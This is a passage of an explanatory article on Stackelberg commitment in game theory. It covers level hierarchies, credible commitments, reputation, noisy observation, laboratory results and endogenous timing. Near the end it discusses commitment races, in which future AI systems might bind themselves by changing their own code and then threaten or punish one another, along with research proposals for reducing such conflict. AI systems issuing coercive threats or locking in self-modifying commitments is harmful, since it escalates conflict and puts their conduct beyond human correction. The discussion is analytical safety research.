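In the game with U and D, this guarantee is 1, compared with 0 against a simple rule. If the players don't randomise, an optimistic leader gets 2 by fixing its action, 3 from a simple rule, and 2 from a rule about plans. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that the leader's guaranteed payoff from a rule about plans always lies between its guaranteed payoffs from fixing an action and from a simple rule, or equals one of them. With further layers, the leader can guarantee only as much as with a simple rule when it acts last, and only as much as with a rule about plans when the follower acts last.

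### One level above the other player

Diffractor, in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a post on an online forum, arranges such rules in a hierarchy. Each level describes what a player takes into account and what it then chooses:

| Level | Takes into account | Chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An action | Always defect |
| 1 | The other's action | An action | A follower that best-responds |
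| 2 | The other's level-1 response | An action | A leader that fixes its output |
| 3 | The other's level-2 procedure | A level-1 response | A leader that announces a rule |
| 4 | The other's level-3 procedure | A level-2 procedure | A player that decides whether to give in to threats |

A follower that faces an announced rule is at level 2. It knows how the leader will respond to each of its actions, so it picks the action that gives it the best outcome, just as an ordinary leader does against a follower.

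Play is well defined when one player is exactly one level above the other, because each step leaves a simpler problem for the next, and neither player needs to know anything that still depends on its own choice. Suppose a level-3 player meets a level-2 player in the prisoner's dilemma. The level-3 player sees that the level-2 player will choose its best action against any response it faces, and decides to copy whatever that player does. The level-2 player sees this and cooperates, so the level-3 player cooperates too.

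The level-3 player doesn't have to be so generous. Nisan suggests in *My take on higher-order game theory* that it could cooperate with probability 0.51r when the other player cooperates with probability r. With the payoffs above, the other player then expects 1 + 0.02r, so it cooperates for certain and gets 1.02, while the level-3 player gets 2.49.

Level 4 is a defence against such rules. Diffractor adds a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, a nuclear strike, which leads to by far the worst outcome for both players. A level-3 player could threaten to use it unless the other cooperates, and then defect when the other cooperates. This works against a player that always takes the best action available under an announced rule. A player gains nothing by threatening an opponent it knows will ignore such threats. Firm 2 could defend itself against the flooding rule in the same way. If firm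 1 knew that firm 2 would make 4 units whatever rule firm 1 announced, firm 1 would do best to make 4 as well.

### Players on the same level

When both players are at level 1, each needs to know the other's action before it can choose its own. In matching pennies, one player copies and the other does the opposite, so no pair of actions is consistent with both responses. With two copiers in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If the players can randomise and their responses change continuously, a fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one consistent pair of mixed strategies, but it doesn't determine which pair the players will reach if there are several. When both players best-respond, the consistent pairs are the Nash equilibria.

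At level 2, each player needs the other's response function, but neither has chosen one. Diffractor considers giving each player both a level-2 procedure and a level-1 response, and finds that the result then depends on whose procedure comes first. In the game of chicken, player 1 goes and player 2 yields when player 1's procedure meets player 2's response, and the roles swap when player 2's procedure meets player 1's response. If both players act on their level-2 procedures, both go, which is the worst outcome for each. A commitment race can end the same way. A player could try to work out the other's level and move one above it, but if both players did this, they would never finish.

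With three players, the problem returns even when one player is a level above the other two, because those two are still on the same level as each other after the highest player has chosen.

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposes a way for equals to play. Each player chooses a partly random response, and both repeatedly apply their responses to each other's latest action. The long-run frequencies of the resulting pairs of actions determine the outcome. For these frequencies to be unique, each player must have at least one action it might take whatever the other does. The method extends to higher levels, where the players draw a pair of rules instead of a pair of actions and then repeat the process one level down.

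In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always copy each other's last action will keep cooperating if both start by cooperating, keep defecting if both start by defecting, and take turns defecting if they start with different actions. If each player instead responds to defection with cooperation on rare occasions, both eventually cooperate in the same round, and they continue to cooperate from then on because each copies the other.

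Kosoy believes, but does not prove, that this is the only outcome of the first-level game that passes a particular stability test. Without the test, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The result also requires the payoff from mutual cooperation to exceed the average of the payoffs from defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector, as it does here (2 against 1.5). Otherwise both players would gain by cooperating less often. Kosoy leaves open whether higher levels always lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

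In Nisan's model, players of equal level also form consistent beliefs about each other. When several pairs of beliefs are consistent, Nisan counts only the pair that is worst for the player. Two copiers are therefore each guaranteed a payoff of only 1, the same as if both defected.

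## Whether the commitment is seen and kept

If firm 1, the leader, could revise its output after firm 2 had settled on 3 units, it would cut its output from 6 units to 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. Firm 2's profit would also rise, from 9 to 13.5. But if firm 2 foresaw the cut, it would make 3.75 units, firm 1 would respond with 4.125, and repeating these adjustments would lead back to 4 units each. So the leader's extra profit depends on firm 2 knowing firm 1's output and being sure that firm 1 can't revise it.

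### Why a statement is not enough

Suppose firm 1 merely announces that it will make 6 units. If firm 2 believed announcements, firm 1 would do better to announce nearly 12. Firm 2 would then make almost nothing, and firm 1 could make about 6 units and earn almost 36. That is almost twice what firm 1 would earn from a real commitment, so firm 2 has good reason to ignore the announcement. Vallée et al. (1999), in *Optimal open loop cheating in dynamic reversed Linear Quadratic Stackelberg games*, derive the best deception of this kind for a leader who announces one plan and carries out another over several periods.

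As Conitzer points out, the leader in the game with U and D has the same problem, because it would always rather play U than keep its word. An announcement can help when the speaker would want to keep to it once the other player believed it, as when one friend tells another which café to meet at. In the duopoly, 4 is the only output firm 1 would want to keep to after announcing it, and firm 1 gains nothing by announcing 4.

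### Arrangements that bind

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, take from Schelling's work the conditions that a commitment must be irreversible and that the leader must communicate it reliably. Schelling's commitment devices include burning the bridge an army would need to retreat, sending an agent who has no authority to concede, and signing a contract that makes backing out expensive.

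A contract has to hold the leader to its commitment even if the follower doesn't respond as expected. Suppose firm 1 agrees to pay a third party a forfeit if it makes anything other than 6 units, and firm 2 chooses its output before firm 1 produces. A forfeit just above 2.25 would stop firm 1 from cutting to 4.5 when firm 2 makes 3. But firm 2 could provoke a breach by making 6 units, since firm 1 would then earn nothing by keeping to 6 and 9 by cutting to 3. With a forfeit of 5, firm 1 would cut and pay, and firm 2 would earn 18. The forfeit therefore has to exceed 9.

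The third party must also refuse to renegotiate. It collects nothing if firm 1 keeps to 6 units, so once firm 2 has made 3, it would accept a payment of 1 to release firm 1 from the contract. Firm 1 would then cut its output and still gain 1.25 after the payment.

Investment can bind a firm by changing what it will want to do later. In the costless duopoly, building a plant for 6 units doesn't bind firm 1, because it can leave part of the plant idle. Suppose instead that capacity costs 3 per unit and production costs nothing more. If both firms choose simultaneously, each builds and uses 3 units of capacity and earns 9. If firm 1 builds 4.5 units first, it can't recover the money by leaving the plant idle, so it uses the full capacity. Firm 2 responds with 2.25 units, and firm 1 earns about 10.1 after paying for the plant. Firm 1 would fully use any plant of up to 5 units but leave part of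 a larger one idle. Avinash Dixit analysed this kind of commitment in 1980.

A leader who can later add to its first choice, but can't reduce it, can commit to doing more but not to doing less. Romano and Yildirim (2005) describe a leader who would like to contribute little so that the other player contributes more. If the leader can contribute again when the follower does, it will, and the result is the Nash outcome. When duopolists sell complements, the leader wants to produce more than its Nash quantity, so its first choice is a credible commitment.

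Firm 1's owner could also let a manager choose output and pay the manager a small share of the sum of the firm's profit and 3 for each unit sold. The manager then maximises q1 × (15 − q1 − q2), so the best response is (15 − q2)/2. This line crosses firm 2's response line at (6, 3), so firm 1 earns the leader's profit, less the manager's pay, even if the firms choose simultaneously. This works only if firm 2 knows the contract and the owner can't secretly replace it.

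### Reputation

A leader that plays repeatedly may not need a binding device, because backing down today can cost it influence tomorrow. To see how much this is worth, limit each firm to its Nash output and its output at the Stackelberg point:

| | Firm 2 makes 3 | Firm 2 makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| **Firm 1 makes 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

Making 4 is better for firm 1 in both columns. Firm 2 prefers to make 3 only if it thinks firm 1 will make 6 with probability at least one half.

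Now suppose firm 1 plays this game every year against a new firm 2, which has seen all of firm 1's past outputs but chooses at the same time as firm 1. If everyone knows that firm 1 cares only about profit and that the game will end after a fixed number of years, backward induction implies that each firm produces 4 units every year. Reinhard Selten called a similar result the chain store paradox in 1978. In his example, a chain store facing a long line of possible entrants never fights any of them, although fighting a few early ones seems an obvious way to scare off the rest.

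In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts resolved the paradox by adding a small chance that the incumbent is a type that always fights. Entrants then stay out until a final stretch of periods, whose length doesn't depend on how long the game is (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). But the prediction depends on which type one adds, since a small chance that the incumbent always gives in would change nothing.

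Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a bound that holds even when many other types are possible, provided there is some positive probability μ that the long-lived player always takes its best pure commitment. Suppose μ is 1 per cent in the example. Each time firm 1 makes 6 when firm 2 thought this less than 50 per cent likely, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability that firm 1 is the type that always makes 6. A probability that starts at 1 per cent can double only six times before passing 100 per cent. So if firm 1 always makes 6, firm 2 fails to respond with 3 in no more than six of the years.

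More generally, if followers best-respond to the commitment whenever they expect it with a probability above q, the number of bad periods is at most

K = log μ / log q.

If the leader's discount factor is δ, so that a payoff next year counts δ times as much as one today, its average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least

δ^K × (Stackelberg payoff) + (1 − δ^K) × (worst payoff from the committed action).

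With six bad years and δ = 0.99, firm 1 gets at least 17.6, close to the 18 it would get from a binding commitment. With δ = 0.9, the bound is 15.2, less than the 16 from the one-shot equilibrium, so the result is informative only about patient leaders. Manea (2016) shows in *Reputation* that in equilibria where the leader doesn't randomise, a very patient leader generally can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff.

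The followers only have to expect 6 units from firm 1; they don't need to be convinced that it is the stubborn type. In some games, however, followers can't learn even what the leader would do. An entrant who stays out, for example, never finds out whether the incumbent would have fought. Levine and Fudenberg weaken the bound for games in which different strategies can look the same.

A reputation may also wear out. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson for followers who see only noisy signals of the leader's actions. Once the leader's reputation is strong, one bad signal barely changes it, so the leader occasionally departs from the committed action. Over time, these lapses reveal that the leader isn't the committed type. The payoff bound still holds because it mostly reflects the early periods, since later ones count for less. A reputation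 can last if the leader's type occasionally changes, or if followers know only the leader's recent record.

The bound can also fail when the same follower returns every year. Firm 2 may suspect that firm 1 makes 6 units only while firm 2 makes 4, and that it would flood the market if firm 2 cut back. Seeing firm 1 make 6 units every year wouldn't disprove this if firm 2 always made 4.

### Plans that stop being optimal

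A leader who commits to a plan for many periods is tempted to revise it in each one. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner would depart from it when free to choose again, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, identified this problem in leader-follower games. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it central to economic policy in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't build flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will build.

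QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans* computes the effect in a duopoly where the price is 10 minus twice the total output, and a firm pays 120 × v² to change its output by v. Both firms start with an output of 1 unit and discount future profits by 4 per cent per period. Quick changes are expensive, so the follower's output today depends on what it expects the leader to produce for many periods ahead.

If the leader can commit to its whole future output path at the start, its discounted profits are worth 150.0 and the follower's 112.7. If neither firm can commit and each adjusts only to current outputs, both earn 133.3. But at any later date, a leader that could start afresh would choose a lower output than it had planned. High output planned for period 10 discourages the follower from expanding in the nine periods before. By period 10 that benefit is in the past, and only the lower price remains.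 The follower takes the leader's path as given, so its own plan stays optimal as time passes.

### When the follower may misread the leader

Even a leader that can't revise its action may gain nothing from moving first. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the slightest noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage.

Suppose that in the earlier two-output duopoly, firm 1 moves first and only once, and firm 2 gets a report of firm 1's output that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which firm 1 makes 6 for certain. Firm 2 would expect 6, dismiss a report of 4 as an error, and make 3 whatever the report. Firm 1 could then earn 20 instead of 18 by making 4. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, firm 1 makes 4 and firm 2 ignores the report and also makes 4, just as if the firms had chosen simultaneously.

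Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, as van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out. With them, this game has three equilibria:

| Chance that firm 1 makes 6 | Chance that firm 2 makes 3 after a report of 6 | Chance that firm 2 makes 3 after a report of 4 | Firm 1's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0 | 16.03 |
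| 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 17.97 |

In the last of these, firm 1 makes 4 just often enough that a report of 4 is as likely to be true as false. Firm 2 is then willing to respond to such a report with 4 about half the time, which makes firm 1 indifferent between its two outputs. As the noise disappears, firm 1's profit approaches 18. This equilibrium exists as long as the report is wrong at most one time in five. Turocy (2016) calculates in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that the limit in Bagwell's own example is one in four.

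van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one near the Stackelberg point. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in generic games with any number of players, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is a limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise vanishes. One can still object that firm 1 has no positive reason to randomise in exactly the required proportions, though this applies to mixed equilibria in general.

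Bagwell's argument also depends on the assumption that firm 1 never makes mistakes. Suppose firm 1 means to make 6 but accidentally makes 4 in 5 per cent of cases, while the report is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. A report of 4 is then more likely to be true than false, so firm 2 responds by making 4. Firm 1 anticipates this and prefers to aim for 6, and neither firm deliberately randomises.

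A small cost of observing the leader causes the same problem as noise. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1 has made 6, it won't pay anything to check, so firm 1 can safely make 4. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games such a cost reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. Commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for example if they choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

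### When some actions look alike

An attacker may be able to count the guards at a gate but not the plainclothes officers inside. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, models a leader whose actions fall into groups that the follower can't see inside. The leader can build a reputation for how often it acts from each group, but within a group it will always do what suits it best. One of the examples is:

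| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without any commitment, the leader plays its dominant action, a, and the follower plays B, which gives the leader a payoff of 2. With full commitment, the leader plays a and b with equal probability, the follower plays A, and the leader's payoff is 6.5.

Suppose the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d. The follower then has no reason to believe a promise to play b, because a always gives the leader more and looks the same. But the leader can credibly promise d as long as the follower plays A no more than half the time, since c is better than d against A and worse against B. The leader does best by mixing a and d equally while the follower mixes A and B equally, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 3.5. This requires the follower to randomise, which the leader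 never needs under full commitment in a finite game. Finding the best partial commitment is NP-hard even if each group of indistinguishable actions contains only two, but it becomes a linear program if a trusted mediator sends private signals to both players.

Partial commitment can also mean committing to a range. If the only commitment firm 1 can make in the original duopoly is to produce at least 5 units, it will produce exactly 5, firm 2 will respond with 3.5, and firm 1 will earn 17.5. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, show that when the leader's options divide its action space into intervals, its payoff is between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. When they don't divide it this way, the leader can get less than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

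### Laboratory tests of noisy observation

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. Each first mover chose S or C, and each second mover responded with S or C. The payoffs, in German marks, had the same structure as the two-output duopoly:

| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

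S with S is the Stackelberg outcome, and C with C is the Nash outcome. Forty students played with perfect observation, 40 with reports that were wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 40 with reports wrong 10 per cent of the time. They played five rounds, each against a different opponent. In the noisy versions, first movers sealed their choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the report on the outside was correct.

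| Chance of a wrong report | First movers choosing S, round 1 | First movers choosing S, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Noise of 10 per cent discouraged first movers from choosing S at first, as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but the effect faded with experience. In another session with 10 per cent noise, 3 of 11 first movers chose S in the first round and 9 of 11 did in each of the last three. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

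Oddly, leaders used their advantage more with slight noise than with none. Huck and Müller think students in the noiseless version understood the game after two rounds and got bored, so some tried C for a change.

The results are less clear as evidence for the mixed equilibrium. First movers chose S about as often as it predicts, but few second movers ever saw a report of C. With 1 per cent noise there were fewer than 20 such cases, and the second mover acted as if the report were true in about three quarters of them, while the equilibrium predicts about half. The data fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that second movers treated reports as facts and first movers learned that they did. After a report of S, second movers chose C in only 16 of 212 cases. Müller's follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, found that the accuracy of the reports explained the results, and not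 merely the knowledge that the other player had moved first.

### Followers who punish the leader

Followers yield less readily to the leader in a fuller quantity duopoly. *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared markets in which one firm chose first with markets in which both chose simultaneously. Firms were either matched at random or kept in fixed pairs. Under both kinds of matching, total output was higher with a leader, which made the markets more efficient. In the simultaneous markets, randomly matched firms settled at the Nash equilibrium, while fixed pairs partly colluded. Fixed pairs with a leader also competed less intensely than randomly matched firms with a leader.

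But the followers' response function was far from the theoretical one. When leaders produced a lot, followers often punished them by producing more than their own best response, and leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theoretical optimum.

A follower can punish the leader cheaply. In the original duopoly, a follower who responds to 6 units with 4 instead of 3 gives up 1 in profit and costs the leader 6. Followers may punish because they dislike earning less than the other player. Suppose firm 2 subtracts half a unit from its payoff for each unit of profit by which it trails firm 1. Its best response to 6 is then 4, which leaves the leader with a profit of 12. Against this follower, firm 1's best commitment is its Nash output of 4 units, so it gains nothing by leading.

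This may also explain why followers cooperated more in Huck and Müller's experiment. They chose payoffs that were unequal in both the Stackelberg and the Nash outcome, so followers couldn't compare the leader's choice with an equal split. In a symmetric duopoly, the Nash outcome is an equal split, and a leader who produces more visibly takes profit from the follower. The follower's payoff includes any spite, so a follower who acts on resentment is still best-responding, and a leader who calculates from profits alone is using the wrong response function.

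## When both players try to lead

Firm 1 earns 18 by making 6 units because firm 2 responds with 3. But firm 2 can reason the same way about firm 1. If each firm fixes 6 units before it learns the other's choice, total output is 12, the price is zero, and both earn nothing, an outcome economists call Stackelberg warfare. Either firm could have earned 9 by making the follower's 3 units.

When both players try to lead, both can sometimes do better than they expected. In the earlier price duopoly, each firm gains when the other charges more, so if both charge the leader's price of 4.29, each earns 33.06 instead of the 32.14 it expected as leader.

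### A test for whether the roles conflict

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet study players who can talk before a game but cannot enforce any agreement. A player might break off the talks by committing to a strategy and leaving the other to respond. They identify the games in which nobody would gain by doing this as the Stackelberg-solvable games, where a single outcome is a Stackelberg point for both players.

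Let G1 be the set of outcomes in which player 2 best-responds, and let v1 be player 1's highest payoff in that set. Let G2 be the set in which player 1 best-responds, and v2 player 2's highest payoff there. An outcome that solves the game belongs to both sets and pays the players v1 and v2. It follows that:

1. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because both players best-respond.
2. If several outcomes solve the game, they all give the same payoffs, because v1 and v2 are single numbers.
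3. No Nash equilibrium gives either player more, because every Nash equilibrium belongs to both G1 and G2.

A game fails the test whenever the players disagree about which Nash equilibrium is best. In the earlier game of chicken, player 1's Stackelberg point is for player 1 to go and player 2 to yield, and player 2's is the reverse. If both commit to going, both get 0.

Even in a solvable game, two leaders can fail to coordinate, because the solution's payoffs are unique but its strategies may not be. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they choose the same café and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either café is a Stackelberg point for both, but if one friend commits to café A and the other to café B, they both get 0.

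### Games that pass and games that fail

When both players try to lead, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if each has a strictly dominant strategy. Each expects the other to play the same action whatever it does, so each does best by playing its own dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection.

One dominant strategy is not enough, as this example from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet illustrates:

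| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is dominant for player 1, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 1. If player 1 commits to Top, player 2 responds with Left, and both get 4. If player 2 leads, player 1 still plays Bottom, and both get 1. The game fails the test, but the players agree that player 1 should lead.

In strictly competitive games, where one player gains exactly when the other loses, every Nash equilibrium is a Stackelberg point for both players. This is because, as in zero-sum games, leading gives neither player more than its Nash payoff.

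Some threat games belong to this class. Suppose two players each choose a threat, and an arbitrator then picks a Pareto-optimal settlement that gives each player at least as much as carrying out the threats would. If one player gets a better settlement by changing its threat, the other gets a worse one. If this game has a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by announcing its threat first.

The linear quantity duopoly has no solution with both firms leading if both are active in the Nash equilibrium. Let a1 and a2 be 12 minus each firm's cost per unit. Firm 1's Nash output is (2a1 − a2)/3. If it leads and firm 2 stays in the market, its output is (2a1 − a2)/2, which is one and a half times as much, as with 6 and 4 here. A solution would have to be the Nash equilibrium, so firm 1's output as leader would have to equal its Nash output, which is possible only if both are zero. A leader that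 shuts the follower out also produces more than its Nash output. A solution therefore exists only when one firm's costs keep it out of the market even in the Nash equilibrium, for example if firm 2's cost is at least 6 per unit and firm 1's is zero.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also use the test to determine when players would have a reason to misreport their payoffs.

### Letting the firms choose when to move

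Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not determine in general which seller would win the lead, but he named a likely winner in one example. The price is 10 minus a hundredth of total output. An older firm pays 2 per unit and 500 in fixed costs, and a more modern one pays 1.5 per unit and 600 in fixed costs. If both produce as leaders, the older firm loses 593.75 and the modern firm loses 487.50, so he expected the modern firm to hold out longer.

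Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, point out that this argument depends on fixed costs. If the modern firm's fixed costs were above 706.25, it would lose more than the older firm, and the same reasoning would make the older firm the leader.

Later theories make the choice of timing part of the game. Hamilton and Slutsky proposed two such games, each with two periods, in *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (1988, published in 1990).

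In the game with observable delay, each firm first announces the period in which it will produce, and the announcement binds it. The firms then choose outputs in the announced order. If they announce the same period, they choose simultaneously and earn 16 each. In this duopoly the announcements have these payoffs:

| | Firm 2 announces early | Firm 2 announces late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 announces early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
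| **Firm 1 announces late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Each firm does better by moving early, whatever the other announces, so both move early and neither leads. The warfare outcome cannot occur, because each firm learns before choosing its output that the other is also moving early. With the payoffs of the price duopoly, the game has two pure equilibria, each with one firm leading and the other following.

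*Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) looks for the weakest conditions on demand and costs that produce each order of moves in quantity duopolies. It largely confirms that simultaneous play is the usual result, though one firm leads under some restrictive conditions. Behavior in the laboratory is less predictable. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) ran the game with observable delay and found that a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second period.

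In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, the action-commitment game, a firm that moves early must commit to an output without knowing whether the other firm is also moving early. A firm that waits sees any early output before choosing its own. This game has three equilibria in pure strategies. In one, both firms commit to 4, and in the other two, one firm commits to 6 and the other waits.

The equilibrium in which both commit to 4 is hard to defend, because waiting is never worse than committing to 4. If the other firm waits, waiting and committing to 4 both earn 16. If the other firm commits, the firm that waited can choose its best response, which is better than 4 unless the other firm committed to exactly 4. That leaves the two equilibria with a leader, and Hamilton and Slutsky had no way to choose between them.

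### Choosing the leader by risk

Suppose each firm chooses only between committing to 6 and waiting:

| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

This is a game of chicken. Committing earns a firm 2 more than waiting if the other firm waits, but 9 less if the other commits. A firm should therefore commit only if it thinks the other will commit with probability below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If each firm commits with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and each earns about 14.7 on average, less than the 16 each would earn if neither could commit.

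Van Damme and Hurkens use a difference in costs to select the leader. Suppose firm 2 pays 1 per unit and firm 1 still pays nothing. Firm 1's output as leader is then 6.5 and firm 2's is 5:

| | Firm 2 commits to 5 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits to 6.5** | 3.25, −2.50 | 21.13, 5.06 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 12.25, 12.50 | 18.78, 11.11 |

Firm 1 is now willing to commit if the chance that firm 2 commits is below about 21 per cent, while firm 2 is willing only if the chance that firm 1 commits is below about 16 per cent. Committing is riskier for firm 2 because it has higher costs, so firm 1 leads if we select the less risky equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this criterion risk dominance.

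The comparison is only a shortcut, because the firms could commit to any output. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore apply Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure. Each firm starts with uncertain beliefs about whether the other will commit, and to what output. It gradually shifts weight from those beliefs to what the other firm would actually do, until the two strategies form an equilibrium. When the cost difference is large, the high-cost firm prefers to wait from the start. When the difference is small, both firms initially plan to commit, and the high-cost firm gives way first. The low-cost firm leads in both cases. Buyers also benefit, because total output is 8.75 when firm 1 leads and 8.5 when firm 2 does.

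In their later work on price competition, van Damme and Hurkens find that the low-cost firm again leads, although both firms would rather follow. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it waits longer. Using the shortcut would give the wrong leader in that market, so the full calculation is worth doing.

However, the prediction for quantities depends on the firms' costs and the number of periods. With equal costs, the procedure selects an equilibrium in which the firms randomise, so it doesn't predict which firm will lead. If the firms have two chances to commit before the final period instead of one, the low-cost firm can safely let the first pass because it expects to win the lead at the second. The high-cost firm knows this, so it commits at the first chance and leads. With three chances, the low-cost firm leads again. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with several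 separate periods describes commitment poorly, and suggest continuous time instead.

Other models make one firm the leader by giving it a different starting position. It may be the only firm that knows demand, be less averse to risk, or face many rivals that are each too small to affect the market. These differences seem a more reliable guide to real markets than the number of periods. In laboratory versions of the action-commitment game, leadership has been extremely rare. Subjects often ended up at the Nash outputs, partly because second movers learned to punish first movers who produced a lot.

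### Commitment races

In the action-commitment game, both firms have their first chance to commit at the same moment. If each could choose its own moment, it would want to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, however unfairly the threat came about. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. Two such agents would each want to commit before learning that the other has.

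Which agent leads depends on the order in which they learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they commit. An agent that hasn't yet learned of the other's commitment can still make its own without adjusting to it. Both therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought or learned much, although they would jointly gain by waiting.

When both players commit, their commitments can clash even if both only want to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained.

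Suppose two players can share 10 units of something, but player 2 has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each player 5 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 6.25 to player 1 and 3.75 to player 2, because player 1 could have gained up to 10 and player 2 only up to 6. If player 1 insists on 6.25 and player 2 insists on 5, their demands total 11.25 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

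Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with future AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, but isn't certain the problem is a big one. The idea of competing commitments is older. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled two bargainers who can each try to commit to a demand and have private information about how much they would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), the bargainers may fail to agree, and when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

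Two bargainers dividing a prize might both try to lead. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, and a bargainer who succeeds demands almost the whole prize. Trying can win a bargainer almost everything if the other's attempt fails, and makes little difference if the other's attempt succeeds, because the bargainer then gets almost nothing either way. Both therefore try, and with probability q² both succeed and end in conflict. At q = 0.9, the probability of conflict is 81 per cent.

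In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, competing commitments end in immediate agreement when the bargainers know each other well enough to renegotiate wasteful outcomes. Bargainers in this model can commit because conceding carries a penalty, and the strength of each commitment depends on the demand itself.

### Replies to the race argument

One common reply is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough that the other player gains nothing by making them. Suppose two players divide 10, and one of them considers 5 each fair. If the other demands 6, the first accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so a player who knows this policy does better by asking for 5.

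*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) objects to the reply because the policy deters an unfair demand only if the other player learns of it and best-responds. But the player using it has deliberately chosen a policy that doesn't depend on the other's demand, and the other may have done the same for the same reason. If both ignore each other's demands, they are again playing a simultaneous game of chicken. Each will then dare if it thinks the other is likely enough to yield, and nothing guarantees that their beliefs match.

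The objection is sound, but it also shows that a race requires each agent to think the other is unlikely to have committed. In the duopoly, a firm gains by committing to 6 only if it thinks there is less than an 18 per cent chance that its rival has done the same. Committing to a large demand becomes less attractive as more agents refuse to yield. Whether a race ends badly therefore depends on how much the agents misjudge each other.

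Another proposal is meant to reduce the damage when demands clash. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published a plan for work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before seeing the other's demand. If they had also agreed to simulate the resulting war and accept its result, they could divide the resource without destroying any of it or having to agree on what is fair.

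Making conflict less harmful may encourage larger demands. An agent might refuse to take part because it expects the other to ask for more once a real war is ruled out. To prevent this, each agent could make the same demand whether or not the other takes part, but the other has to be able to verify this. The agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. The Center treats the conditions under which each agent would want to take part as an open question.

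### Learners that both act as leader

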